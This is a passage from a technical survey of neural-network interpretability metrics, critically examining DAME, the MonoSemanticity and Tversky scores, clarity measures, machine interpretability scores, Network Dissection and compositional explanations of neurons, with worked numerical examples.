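O'Mahony and colleagues then used mid-range images to correct biases in classifiers of real photographs. They removed images whose labels looked wrong, clustered the rest, inspected the clusters by eye and retrained only the final layer on a balanced selection. One classifier labelled celebrities as blonde or not blonde, and only 1% of its training images showed blond men. Accuracy on the group it classified worst rose from 47.8% to 85.5%, while average accuracy fell from 95.4% to 90.9%. On a second task, telling water birds from land birds against misleading backgrounds, worst-group accuracy rose from 68.4% to 87.8% and average accuracy fell by less than a percentage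 point.

These gains are weaker evidence about neurons than the shapes experiment. An output neuron's activation is near zero when the classifier is uncertain about that neuron's class, so mid-range images tend to be hard to classify. Retraining on hard images can help even if nobody has learned anything about the neuron. A neuron in a hidden layer has no assigned class, so a mid-range activation there doesn't indicate the same uncertainty, and O'Mahony and colleagues left hidden layers to later work.

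### Testing a description below the top

In October 2026, *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) introduced a more systematic way to test weaker activations. Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME) scores the latents of sparse autoencoders by testing how well a description based on a latent's strongest activations predicts the order of weaker ones.

Testing a description on randomly chosen text fails for latents that rarely fire. Zhang and Wang imagine a polysemantic latent that fires on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, together about 0.01% of tokens. Suppose its description mentions only Socrates. There is about a 90% chance that the latent never fires in a random sample of 1,000 tokens. In that case, a judge who always predicts "does not fire" scores 100%, and the test doesn't reveal that the description omits Los Angeles. Latents that fire almost everywhere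 have the reverse problem, because they may fire on every text in a random sample.

DAME instead draws test examples from different parts of each latent's own activation range. A small language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, reads the 20 text sequences with the strongest activations and writes a one-sentence description. DAME sets those 20 aside and forms three groups from the remaining sequences: the 20 strongest, the next 20, and the 20 weakest, which may include some where the latent is inactive. Each of 20 questions presents one example from each group, and the same language model ranks the three by activation, given only the description. The latent's score is the share of questions where the model gets the whole order right. Three examples have six possible orders, so guessing would score about 17%.

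Zhang and Wang checked the scoring rule on 80 synthetic latents. For each one, they compared the correct description with a false one that swapped the high and middle activations but still predicted correctly when the latent would fire. DAME scored the correct description higher for all 80. A method that predicts activations on a fixed scale did so for 67, and methods that only test whether a latent fires did so for at most 22.

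In practice, DAME covers less of the range than this suggests. Its typical sample is 1,600 sequences of 16 tokens. If a latent fires on 1,000 of those sequences, DAME takes both the high and middle groups from ranks 21 to 60 and tests almost nothing between those ranks and the weakest sequences. DAME helps with moderately uncommon latents, but it excludes any that fire on fewer than 80 sequences, including the very rare ones that motivated the method. The Socrates and Los Angeles latent, for example, would fire only two or three times in a sample of 25,600 tokens.

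### The Q1 band

The "dominance" in DAME's name is a latent's share of all the activation on a given token. If three latents are active with values of 6, 3 and 1, their dominances are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. In general, for latent $i$ with activation $f_i(x)$ on token $x$,

$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|f_i(x)|}{\sum_j |f_j(x)|}$$

Zhang and Wang average this over all tokens, rank the eligible latents by the result and divide them into four equal bands. Q1, the band with the highest average dominance, is a group of latents, not a range of activations. They run the same test on the latents in every band, using high, middle and low examples.

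Across more than 600 SAEs, Q1 latents ranked the three examples correctly 61.8% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the other three bands. Q1 scored lower in 65.2% of the SAEs. The difference is small, and it reversed in one family of SAEs trained on GPT-2 Small, where Q1 scored 2.7 points higher. The overall difference matters because the latents with the largest shares of activation have the most influence on any explanation built from an SAE.

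Running DAME on every SAE takes a lot of compute, so during training developers often rely on three measurements that take less: the proportion of latents that almost never fire, the number of latents active on each input, and the reconstruction error. Zhang and Wang combined these into a composite score and compared it with DAME scores across types of SAE. The rank correlation was 0.71 for Q1 but only 0.36 for all latents together. Even for Q1, the composite was poor at identifying the best SAEs, since its top ten shared only one or two with DAME's.

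Zhang and Wang did not test why the two correlations differ. Their comment that the composite is useful to people who care mainly about a latent's strongest activations does not follow, because the same questions apply to Q1 latents across their range as to any others. Reconstruction error is a more plausible explanation. Latents with large shares of the activation contribute most to rebuilding the original vector, so the error mainly reflects how well they fit. A latent with a tiny share could respond to unrelated things and barely change the error.

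Both correlations are also imprecise. The p-value reported for the weaker one, 0.012, implies a sample of about 48 types of SAE, so the 95% confidence intervals are very roughly 0.5 to 0.8 for the stronger correlation and 0.1 to 0.6 for the weaker. Since the overall score includes Q1, the composite's correlation with the other three bands is probably lower than 0.36. Good training metrics therefore don't give much assurance that most of an SAE's latents are monosemantic.

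### From latents to neurons

DAME's procedure would work on neurons, because it needs only a description and a set of recorded activations, but its scores can't be interpreted the same way as for SAE latents. Most SAE latents are exactly zero on any given input, so it is clear when one is inactive. Neurons in many language models use smoother functions than ReLU, so their activations are rarely exactly zero and can be slightly negative. Anyone applying DAME to these neurons would have to decide whether a negative activation counts as weak or as a response in its own right. Dominance would also mean less, since the total activation on each token would be spread over thousands of neurons.

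A low score would also need careful interpretation. Under superposition, even a neuron with one main feature picks up some interference, which could disturb the order of its weaker activations. The description might be poor, or the judge might misapply a good one. Zhang and Wang acknowledge that the judge's errors limit every method of this kind.

The JavaScript experiment used the true language of each function instead of the judge, which is possible only when a corpus has the right labels. Language labels cannot be used to explain why a neuron fires more strongly on one JavaScript function than on another. A DAME-style test could compare how well descriptions such as "JavaScript code" and "JavaScript callback functions" account for these differences.

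## Scoring how alike a neuron's activating images are

If a neuron in an image model responds to one feature, the images that activate it should resemble each other, and another model can measure that resemblance without anyone having to describe what the images share. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (Pach, Karthik et al., 2025) bases its MonoSemanticity score on this idea. Unlike a list of top examples, the score uses every image in a dataset, so it also reflects the neuron's weaker activations.

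Pach and colleagues mainly studied the image encoder of CLIP, an OpenAI model that maps images and captions to a shared vector space. They compared CLIP's ordinary neurons with the latents of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations. The ordinary neurons are coordinates of the hidden state or the final output vector, as in the BERT experiment, so the results may not apply to MLP neurons.

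### How the score works

First, a separate model called an image encoder turns each image into a vector. The published results use DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions. The similarity $s_{nm}$ of images $n$ and $m$ is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

The next step rescales the neuron's activations to run from 0 to 1. If $a_n$ is the activation on image $n$, the rescaled value is

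$$\tilde{a}_n = \frac{a_n - a_{\min}}{a_{\max} - a_{\min}}$$

where $a_{\min}$ and $a_{\max}$ are the neuron's lowest and highest activations in the dataset. Each pair of images then gets a weight, which is the product of its two rescaled activations. A pair has a weight of 1 if both images activate the neuron as strongly as any image does, and 0 if either image is at the bottom of the range. The score is the weighted average of the similarities:

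$$\text{MS} = \frac{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m \, s_{nm}}{\sum_{n<m} \tilde{a}_n \tilde{a}_m}$$

This is the formula in the NeurIPS conference proceedings. The formula in the preprint of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* divides by the number of pairs instead of the sum of their weights.

### Four neurons with the same top 20

An invented example shows how much the weaker activations matter. A dataset has 1,000 images, of which 20 show dogs. Each pair of dog images has a similarity of 0.8, and every other pair has a similarity of 0.01. Four neurons have a rescaled activation of 1 on the dog images but differ in their activations on the other 980. Rescaling always gives at least one image an activation of 0, so in the last three rows one non-dog image is at 0 and the other 979 share the value shown.

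| Activation on the other images | MonoSemanticity score | Result with the preprint's formula |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.0003 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 0.0004 |
| 0.5 | 0.011 | 0.0029 |

For the first neuron, only the 190 pairs of dogs have any weight, so the score is their average similarity. For the last neuron, those pairs still have a total weight of 190, but all the other pairs together have a weight of about 129,500, so the score is close to the average similarity of the whole dataset. Even a background activation of 1% of the maximum cuts the score by more than half.

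The score is therefore higher for neurons that fire sparsely, as well as for those whose activating images are alike. This is reasonable if the weaker activations are responses to other features, but here they are nearly constant. The last neuron has the same activation on 979 images and a higher one on every dog, so it distinguishes dogs from those images perfectly. Its score is low because one image has an activation of 0. Without that image, rescaling would move the other 979 activations from 0.5 to 0, and the score would rise from 0.011 to 0.80.

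The preprint's formula reverses the order of the first and last neurons because it divides by the total number of image pairs, even if few of those images activate the neuron. It can't be the formula behind the reported results, because both versions of the paper report scores of 1.00. The preprint's formula could approach that score only if nearly every image activated the neuron fully and they all looked identical.

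### Why ordinary neurons score 0.01

In each of the five CLIP layers that Pach and colleagues tested, the best ordinary neuron scored 0.01. The best SAE latent scored between 0.57 and 0.86, even when the SAE had only as many latents as the layer had neurons. With 64 times as many latents, the best score was 1.00 in every layer. Pach and colleagues conclude that SAEs are much better at separating concepts than ordinary neurons are.

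We can learn very little about the neurons from the 0.01, however. According to the preprint's appendix, ordinary neurons averaged 0.0135 in all five layers, with a standard deviation of at most 0.0004, so thousands of neurons with different top images got practically the same score. This is probably because coordinates of the hidden state take positive and negative values, so most images end up somewhere in the middle of the range after rescaling. Pach and colleagues used 50,000 images, which form about 1.25 billion pairs, and a neuron's top 16 images account for only 120 of them. Even at several times the typical weight, those 120 pairs can't noticeably change the score, which stays close to the average similarity of all images.

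The scores of SAE latents are more informative. A latent must fire on similar images to score high. Firing rarely isn't enough, because a latent that fired on only 20 unrelated photographs would also score close to the dataset's average. The results are good evidence that many latents fire on images that look alike, but they don't show how alike the top images of ordinary neurons are.

Sparsity also affects comparisons between SAEs. Pach and colleagues trained SAEs on CLIP's last layer with different limits on the average number of latents active per image:

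| Active latents per image | Average score | Variance of the activations explained |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 31.3% |
| 10 | 0.19 | 60.6% |
| 20 | 0.16 | 66.8% |
| 50 | 0.07 | 74.9% |

With a limit of one, the SAE more or less sorts images into groups and represents each image by its group. The images in a group are bound to be similar, but the SAE loses more than two thirds of the variance in the layer's activations.

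The best score in a layer is also a poor summary, because it tends to rise with the number of latents. In the last layer, the average score for one type of SAE fell from 0.23 to 0.13 as the SAE grew from four to 64 times the layer's width, while the best score rose from 0.89 to 1.00. If a latent fires on only two images, its score is the similarity between them, so a perfect score may only mean that the dataset contains two nearly identical photographs.

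### The encoder sets the baseline

An ordinary neuron's score depends heavily on the encoder. The best ordinary neurons in CLIP scored 0.01 with DINOv2 as the encoder, but 0.50 when an analysis in the preprint's appendix used a CLIP model instead.

*Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (Filus and Pokuciński, July 2026) reports measurements that explain the difference. The average similarity between images was 0.52 with CLIP, 0.33 with BLIP2 (another vision-language model) and 0.07 with DINOv3 (the successor to DINOv2). CLIP's vectors all lean in a common direction, a property called anisotropy, so even two unrelated photographs have a similarity of about 0.5. When Filus and Pokuciński scored the same SAEs with each encoder, CLIP gave the highest scores and DINOv3 the lowest.

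The ordinary neurons fit this explanation well. When scored with a CLIP encoder, they averaged 0.48 in every layer of CLIP that Pach and colleagues tested, and also in SigLIP, a similar model from Google. The baseline therefore seems to come almost entirely from the encoder and the images rather than the neurons.

The encoder also changes the gap between neurons and latents. In the last layer of CLIP, the best latent of an SAE as wide as the layer scored 0.85 with the CLIP encoder and 0.82 with DINOv2. It beat the best ordinary neuron by 0.35 with CLIP and by 0.81 with DINOv2. One could correct for this by subtracting the average similarity of all images and dividing by 1 minus that average. If we take the ordinary neurons' average as the baseline, the best latent scores 0.71 with CLIP and 0.82 with DINOv2, and the best ordinary neuron scores close to zero with both.

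This correction does not change which images an encoder treats as similar. A neuron that responds only to stripes could score low, because the encoder compares whole images and a zebra, a striped shirt and a pedestrian crossing have little else in common. Photographs of dogs on grass would score high whether the neuron responded to dogs, to grass or to both.

### A score without an image encoder

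Filus and Pokuciński propose an alternative, the Tversky score, which compares images by which latents they activate. They named it after the psychologist Amos Tversky, who described similarity in terms of the features two things share and the features only one of them has.

For each image, they list the latents whose activation is above that latent's average in the training data. To score a latent, they take the images on which it is active, draw up to 1,000 random pairs and average the overlap between the two lists. If $B_n$ is the set of latents active on image $n$, the overlap is

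$$\frac{|B_n \cap B_m|}{|B_n \cup B_m|}$$

which is intersection over union, applied to sets of latents. The general version can give different weights to the latents found only in the first image and those found only in the second, but Filus and Pokuciński set both weights to 1.

The score assumes that a latent for one concept appears in a consistent context. For example, a latent for bird wings tends to fire together with latents for beaks and feathers. The assumption holds less well for features that occur in many settings. A stripe latent would fire alongside zebra latents in one image and clothing latents in another, so it would score low even if it responded only to stripes. A group of redundant latents that always fire together would raise each other's scores.

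The score also depends on the number of active latents, because every pair of images has at least the scored latent in common. If ten latents are active on each image, the overlap can't be lower than 1/19, or 0.053. With 64 active latents, the minimum is 1/127, or 0.008. SAEs limited to ten active latents reportedly score higher than those with 32 or 64, at least for one of the two SAE types, but part of that difference comes from the higher minimum.

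For the same reason, the Tversky score would not reliably compare latents with ordinary neurons. About half of a layer's ordinary neurons activate above their own average on any given image. Two random halves of a layer overlap by one third, so neurons could score about 0.33 without being selective. Filus and Pokuciński report an average of 0.084 for one SAE.

Within an SAE, the Tversky and MonoSemanticity scores often rank latents similarly. The rank correlations were between 0.50 and 0.93 for SAEs trained on DINOv3, but ranged from 0.22 to 0.90 for those trained on CLIP. Filus and Pokuciński also tested which score better predicts the effect of deleting latents. They trained a linear classifier on the latents of each SAE, removed the ones that mattered most for a class and measured the loss of accuracy on that class. With four latents removed, the correlation between an SAE's average score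 and this loss was:

| Model the SAEs were trained on | Tversky score | MonoSemanticity score |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| BLIP2 | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| DINOv3 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The Tversky score did better only for CLIP, where the encoder's high baseline affects the competing score most. Each correlation is based on only 18 SAEs, and differences in sparsity could account for much of it. Removing four latents can eliminate 40% of an image's active latents if it has ten, but only 6% if it has 64. Sparser SAEs would therefore lose more accuracy, and they also tend to have higher Tversky scores.

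### Comparing only the strongest images

A fairer way to compare ordinary neurons with latents is to measure similarity among only each one's top images. Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) did this for DINOv2 in *DUNE*. The DUNE method splits a neuron into subunits. It identifies which neurons in the previous layer drive each of the strongest activations, groups activations with similar causes and builds one subunit per group. The subunits always add up to the original neuron, so the model's behaviour doesn't change.

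Two of the measures in the paper, which Bağcı and colleagues adapted from earlier work by Dreyer and colleagues, use the 30 images that activate a unit most strongly. Clarity is the average similarity of all pairs, according to a CLIP encoder. Polysemanticity comes from sorting the 30 images into two clusters and computing

$$1 - \text{similarity of the two cluster centres}$$

This second measure is useful because an average can't distinguish one loose group from two tight ones. Suppose that two dog images have a similarity of 0.8, as do two violin images, and that a dog and a violin have a similarity of 0.5. For three invented neurons, the measures give:

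| Top 30 images | Clarity | Two-cluster polysemanticity |
|---|---|---|
| 15 dogs and 15 violins | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| 30 loosely related images, all equally similar | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 29 dogs and one violin | 0.78 | 0.44 |

Clarity is the same for the first two neurons, but the two-cluster measure correctly distinguishes them. In the third row, the best division into two clusters puts the violin in a cluster of its own, so a neuron with one stray image looks more polysemantic than one that responds equally to dogs and violins. Reporting the size of the smaller cluster would reveal this problem.

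Pach and colleagues used two types of SAE, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. The SAEs in the table below had eight times as many latents as DINOv2's layer had neurons. All values are averages on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Units | Clarity (higher is better) | Two-cluster polysemanticity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neurons | 59.9 | 23.5 |
| Basic SAE | 54.8 | 22.9 |
| BatchTopK SAE | 62.9 | 16.5 |
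| Matryoshka SAE | 63.5 | 15.2 |
| DUNE subunits | 68.0 | 15.1 |

By this standard, the better SAEs score modestly higher than ordinary neurons. If unrelated images have a similarity of about 50 on this scale, as the other measurements of CLIP suggest, ordinary neurons are about 10 points above that baseline and the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs about 13. The basic SAE scored lower on clarity than ordinary neurons, but it also reconstructed the layer poorly. On the MonoSemanticity score, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs of the same relative width averaged 0.19 and 0.22 in CLIP's last layer, 14 to 16 times the average for ordinary neurons. The models differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the contrast suggests that much of the gap in MonoSemanticity scores comes from how that score treats weaker activations.

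Those activations may still reflect a real difference in selectivity. Bağcı and colleagues also chose the single concept that best explained each unit, then predicted the unit's activation on new images from a separate model's estimate of how strongly that concept was present. The correlation between predicted and actual activations averaged 0.10 for ordinary neurons and 0.30 for both the BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs. A constant background doesn't affect a correlation, so this test avoids the problem in the example with 1,000 images. A single concept explains a latent's full range of activations better than an ordinary neuron's, but not especially well in either case.

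Clarity can also disagree with direct judgements of the images. Semi-NMF, an older method for breaking activations into parts, ranked first when three vision-language models compared grids of each unit's top nine images. But its clarity was 55.9, lower than that of the ordinary neurons. The models could count any shared property, such as a colour or texture, whereas clarity depends on the encoder's comparison of whole images. The models were also given nine images instead of 30, which could explain part of the disagreement.

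### What the user study tested

Pach and colleagues checked the MonoSemanticity score against human judgment with 1,000 questions, answered by 71 users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Each question showed two grids, each with the 16 images that activated one neuron or latent most strongly. Users chose the grid whose images looked more alike and more focused on one thing. Three users answered each question, and the researchers took the majority answer.

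The majority agreed with the score in 82.8% of cases. Agreement was 56.6% when the two scores were less than 0.1 apart and rose to 100% when they were between 0.8 and 0.9 apart. The 56.6% figure comes from 126 questions and has a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 65%, so when the scores were close, the majority may have agreed with them no more often than chance.

The overall figure treats all differences between 0 and 0.9 as equally common, but small differences are more common. Scores in one of the SAEs had a standard deviation of 0.19, which implies a typical difference of about 0.2 between two random latents. At that difference, users agreed with the score about two thirds of the time. Scores from a CLIP encoder matched the users' choices about as often as scores from DINOv2, so the two encoders can rank image sets similarly even though their baselines are far apart.

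The study validates the score for comparing displayed sets of images, but not as a measure of a neuron's whole behaviour, because users saw only the strongest activations. In the example with 1,000 images, the first and last neurons have scores of 0.80 and 0.011, a difference that corresponds to 96% agreement in the study. Yet the two neurons have the same top 20 images, so users could be shown identical grids and would have to guess.

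Users were also asked a question close to what the score computes. Their agreement with the score shows that DINOv2's measure of image similarity matches people's judgments, but they did not have to name a feature or predict whether the neuron would fire on a new image.

Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, compared the MonoSemanticity score with a test that does involve prediction. They adapted the describe-and-predict method used for language-model latents by replacing the texts with captions of image patches. Across 27 combinations of SAE type, image model and dataset, prediction accuracy did not correlate with the score.

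It is unclear how much this counts against the score. The averages in this study ranged from 0.0004 to 0.106. For every image model and dataset, the SAE with the most active latents scored highest and the sparsest scored lowest. Pach and colleagues found the opposite. The preprint's formula would produce this reversal, so Chiaburu and colleagues may have used it. Their SAEs also worked on patches instead of whole images, which could have lowered the scores.

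### Predicting new images from the extremes

The machine interpretability score, an earlier measure, does test prediction. *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced it to automate an experiment with people. In that experiment, people see one set of images that strongly activate a unit and another set that barely activate it, then choose which of two new images activates the unit more strongly. The unit counts as interpretable if people usually choose correctly.

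Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participants with a model trained to match human judgments of image similarity. The model measures how much more each new image resembles the strongly activating set than the weakly activating one. A unit's score is how clearly this comparison picks out the right image, averaged over many choices. The scores correlated well with results from earlier human experiments. In a new experiment, people also did better on high-scoring units than on low-scoring ones.

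Automation made it possible to score more than 70 million units in 835 image models. Models that classified images more accurately tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared during training. A layer's depth and width also affected its scores.

Unlike the MonoSemanticity score, this measure uses weakly activating images as a contrast, so any baseline similarity that all images share largely cancels out. But a neuron can be predictable without being selective. A neuron that fires on both dogs and violins could still score well, because a new picture of a violin resembles some of the strongly activating images and few of the weakly activating ones. The new images also come only from the two ends of the neuron's activation range, so the measure doesn't test how it responds to images in between.

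## Network Dissection and the use of activation maps

An activation map, the grid of a neuron's activations across an image, can often show which part of the image the neuron responds to. If a neuron fires on photographs of dogs on grass, high values on the dogs and low values on the grass are evidence that it responds to dogs. Comparing whole images can't show which of the two it responds to. Most methods that score the overlap between activation maps and labelled objects build on Network Dissection, which a team at MIT published in 2017.

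### From a coarse grid to a full-size image

Maps from deep convolutional layers are coarse because the grid shrinks as it passes through the network. *filter visualization.ipynb*, a notebook for the Caffe software library, lists the grid sizes for a version of AlexNet. The input is 227 by 227 pixels, but the third and fourth convolutional layers produce 13 by 13 grids, so each cell corresponds to a square about 17 pixels wide. To compare a map with an outline, researchers enlarge the map to the size of the image, usually with bilinear interpolation, which gives each new pixel a weighted average of the nearest four cells.

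Enlarging an activation map can't add detail that the original grid lacked. Suppose a lamp post 5 pixels wide runs through a column of cells 17 pixels wide. Even if a neuron detects lamp posts perfectly, the IoU between the post and a highlighted region one cell wide can be at most 5/17, or about 0.29.

The size of a highlighted patch can also reflect the strength of the activation instead of the size of the object. Suppose one cell is active, its neighbours are at zero, and we highlight every pixel above a threshold. If the cell's activation is 10% above the threshold, the highlight is about 3 pixels across. The highlight grows to 17 pixels at twice the threshold and 26 pixels at four times the threshold, even if the object stays the same size.

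An activation map shows where a neuron fires, but the part of the image that made it fire may be elsewhere. Each cell's activation depends on its receptive field, the area of the image that feeds into it, and in deep layers this is much larger than the area the cell covers on the map. A neuron could fire at the centre of a dog because of the grass around it.

This problem is worse in Transformers. An MLP neuron in a vision Transformer has one activation per image patch, and these activations form a map. A common design divides a 224-pixel image into a 14-by-14 grid of patches, so the map's resolution is similar to AlexNet's. But attention lets every patch take in information from the whole image, even in early layers, so a neuron can fire on a patch of sky because of a dog elsewhere. Many of these models also have an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch, so activations on it don't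 appear on the map. *CoSy* (2024), a framework for evaluating neuron descriptions, describes Network Dissection and its best-known extension as applicable mainly to convolutional neurons.

### How Network Dissection scores a unit

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou et al., 2017) merged five image collections into a dataset called Broden. Its labels cover 1,197 concepts in six categories: objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, but texture and scene labels cover the whole image. A pixel can have several labels. For example, a black pixel on a cat's left front leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

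The method treats each unit, meaning one channel of a convolutional layer, as if its job were to outline a concept. It first runs every image through the network and finds the threshold that the unit's activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all grid locations. It then enlarges each map and keeps the pixels at or above the threshold. If $M_k(x)$ is the set of pixels kept for unit $k$ on image $x$, and $L_c(x)$ is the set labelled with concept $c$, the score is

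$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The sums run over all images that have at least one label in the same category as $c$. Firing on an image without the concept enlarges the union and so lowers the score.

Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its IoU with some concept is above 0.04, and they label it with its highest-scoring concept. They report that other cutoffs changed the number of detectors in each network but not how the networks ranked.

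### What an IoU of 0.048 means

Suppose that a neuron fires on 1,000 pixels, a concept covers 10,000, and they share 500. Together they cover 1,000 + 10,000 − 500 = 10,500 pixels, so the IoU is 500/10,500, or 0.048. The neuron passes the cutoff of 0.04, yet half of its firing lies off the concept, and it misses 95% of the concept. The first row of the table shows this neuron, and the others show different neurons scored against the same concept:

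| Pixels where the neuron fires | Pixels shared with the concept | IoU | Share of firing on the concept | Share of the concept covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 0.048 | 50% | 5% |
| 500 | 500 | 0.050 | 100% | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.100 | 100% | 10% |
| 10,000 | 909 | 0.048 | 9% | 9% |

A neuron that fires on 500 pixels, all of them on the concept, scores barely higher than one that also fires on 500 pixels elsewhere, because the concept is so large that the extra 500 hardly change the union. The last neuron has the same IoU as the first, although 91% of its firing is off the concept. Both percentages are therefore worth reporting with the IoU. *Are there any ‘object detectors’ in the hidden layers of CNNs trained* found that precision, the share of firing on the concept, gave misleadingly high estimates of selectivity in AlexNet, so precision isn't enough by itself.

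The 0.5% threshold keeps scores low, so a cutoff of 0.04 is less lenient than it looks. In a dataset of 200,000 pixels, the threshold highlights 1,000. If the concept covers 5% of the dataset, or 10,000 pixels, the IoU can be at most 0.10, and only when every highlighted pixel lies on the concept. For a concept that covers a larger share $f$ of the dataset, the limit is $0.005/f$, so no unit could be a detector of something that covers more than an eighth of all pixels. These limits are approximate for real units, because enlarging a map changes the highlighted area and the sums leave out some images.

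If a neuron fired on 1,000 random pixels, about 50 of them would belong to the concept, for an IoU of 0.005. The neuron in the example fires on 500 of the concept's pixels, so its firing is clearly related to the concept, but the neuron is not selective for it.

### How many units pass

Bau and colleagues compared networks by unique detectors, the number of different concepts that have at least one detector. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet had the most, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. Networks trained to classify places had more than those trained to classify the objects in ImageNet, perhaps because a scene contains many objects. Most detectors in the early layers were for colours and textures, and the later layers had more for objects and parts.

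Part of ResNet's lead comes from its size. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the study, reports that VGG had the most unique detectors per unit. Tripling the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer also produced many more unique detectors, with almost no change in accuracy.

Exact counts are available for some layers. MIT CSAIL's *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* belongs to a series of result pages from the project. Going by their web addresses, they cover these versions of AlexNet:

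| Training | Layer | Detectors | Unique concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, 9 steps | 3 | 55 of 384 | 10 |
| Places, about 300,000 steps | 3 | 101 of 384 | 38 |
| Places, about 12,000 steps | 5 | 88 of 256 | 29 |
| Places, 1.2 million steps | 5 | 102 of 256 | 64 |
| Places, 2.4 million steps | 5 | 99 of 256 | 61 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 13 of 96 | 7 |
| Matching video frames to sound | 5 | 48 of 256 | 21 |

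After nine training steps, when a network had learned almost nothing, its third layer already had more than half as many detectors as the trained version. Many of them were for the texture "chequered" or for sky. Filters with random weights still respond to contrast and brightness, which is apparently enough for them to count as detectors. The number of unique concepts detected is a better sign of learning. In layer 5 it more than doubled between 12,000 and 1.2 million steps, while the number of detectors rose by only 16%.

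Even the best detectors outline their concepts loosely. Among the examples on Bau and colleagues' project page, the highest IoU was 0.293, for a ResNet unit that detects trains. The best dog unit scored 0.216, and the best house unit 0.142.

Human judgments give a higher count. For AlexNet trained on places, Bau and colleagues showed people the regions that activated each unit most strongly and asked whether another person's short description fitted them. They agreed for 194 of the 256 units in layer 5, about twice as many as pass the IoU test. Broden has no label for some of the things people described, which probably explains part of the gap. People may also have seen patterns in the top examples that don't hold across the dataset. A second group accepted the human descriptions of these 194 units 91% of the time and Network Dissection's labels 71% of the time. In layer 1, the figures were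 82% and 37%.

### Rotating the axes

Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units match more concepts than random directions in activation space. They took the 256 units in layer 5 of AlexNet, drew a random rotation matrix $Q$, and replaced the activation vector $f(x)$ with $Qf(x)$. Each new axis is a random mixture of all 256 units. The rotation loses no information, because a network can undo it before its next layer.

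The full rotation reduced the number of unique detectors by 80%, and smaller rotations reduced it less. If concepts lay along most directions, the rotated axes would have matched about as many concepts as the units do. Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on places and one on ImageNet, and interpretability dropped in both. They also retrained the later layers of a network with and without the rotation. Accuracy was 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without, so the rotated activations were about as useful for the task.

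Two differences could explain why this result seems to contradict the BERT experiment, in which random directions produced patterns as often as single neurons did. There is more reason to expect features to line up with convolutional units than with BERT's hidden-state coordinates. The experiments also used different measurements. Zhou and colleagues show rotated axes whose top images look highly consistent, including one for heads, but whose IoU over the whole dataset is lower than that of the best single unit, so looking only at top images could miss part of the effect.

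The experiment shows that single units match labelled concepts better than random mixtures do, but not that they are the best directions available. Under superposition, a feature might lie along a particular combination of four units, and a random rotation, which mixes all 256, would almost never produce an axis in that direction. The method also finds detectors in rotated layers. In what appears to be a full rotation of AlexNet's fourth layer, 49 of 384 axes still passed the cutoff, covering 17 concepts.

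Batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations during training, can have a similar effect to rotation. It greatly reduced the number of detectors in AlexNet, while accuracy rose slightly, from 50.0% to 50.5%. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation lets the network's axes rotate more easily as it learns.

### What the label leaves out

Network Dissection can only label a unit with a concept from Broden, so it uses the nearest one available. People described one unit in AlexNet's fourth layer as detecting windows, while its Network Dissection label was "chequered". They described another as detecting horizontal lines, and its label was "crosswalk". In both cases, the label and the human description could each partly describe the same visual pattern.

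Reporting only the best label can also hide polysemanticity, because a unit can pass the test for several concepts and still count as a detector of only one. Unit 225 in one layer of GoogLeNet is among the network's two best dog detectors, with an IoU of 0.152, but Zhou and colleagues note that it also fires on horses. Another unit with a good score for aeroplanes fires on both jets and white ellipsoids.

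The threshold discards 99.5% of locations, so Network Dissection has the same blind spot for weaker activations as top-activating examples.

Overlap between a unit's activations and a concept doesn't show that the concept causes the unit to fire either. A unit that fires on trains might respond to the carriages, to the rails beneath them or to a texture that trains have. When Zhou and colleagues retrained an ImageNet network to classify places, a unit that had detected white dogs became a waterfall detector. They found that a unit's old and new concepts often shared colours or textures, so the dog unit may have responded partly to white, shaggy surfaces all along, although retraining also changed its weights. Editing an image and measuring the unit's response is a more direct test, and the automated agent MAIA makes such edits.

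### Logical combinations of concepts

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, extended Network Dissection by letting a description combine concepts with AND, OR and NOT. The best short formula for one unit was "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". A formula picks out a set of pixels, just as a single label does, so the same IoU measure applies.

There are far too many formulas to test them all, so Mu and Andreas used a beam search. It scores each concept on its own and keeps the ten best. It then combines each of these with every other concept, again keeps the ten best, and repeats this until the formulas reach a chosen length. They applied the search, with 1,105 possible concepts, to the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a smaller ResNet trained on places.

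The average IoU rose from 0.059 for the best single concept to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. For example, the best single label for unit 106 was "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula, which included tennis courts, baseball fields and volleyball courts but excluded football fields, had an IoU of 0.17. The unit seems to detect sports grounds in general.

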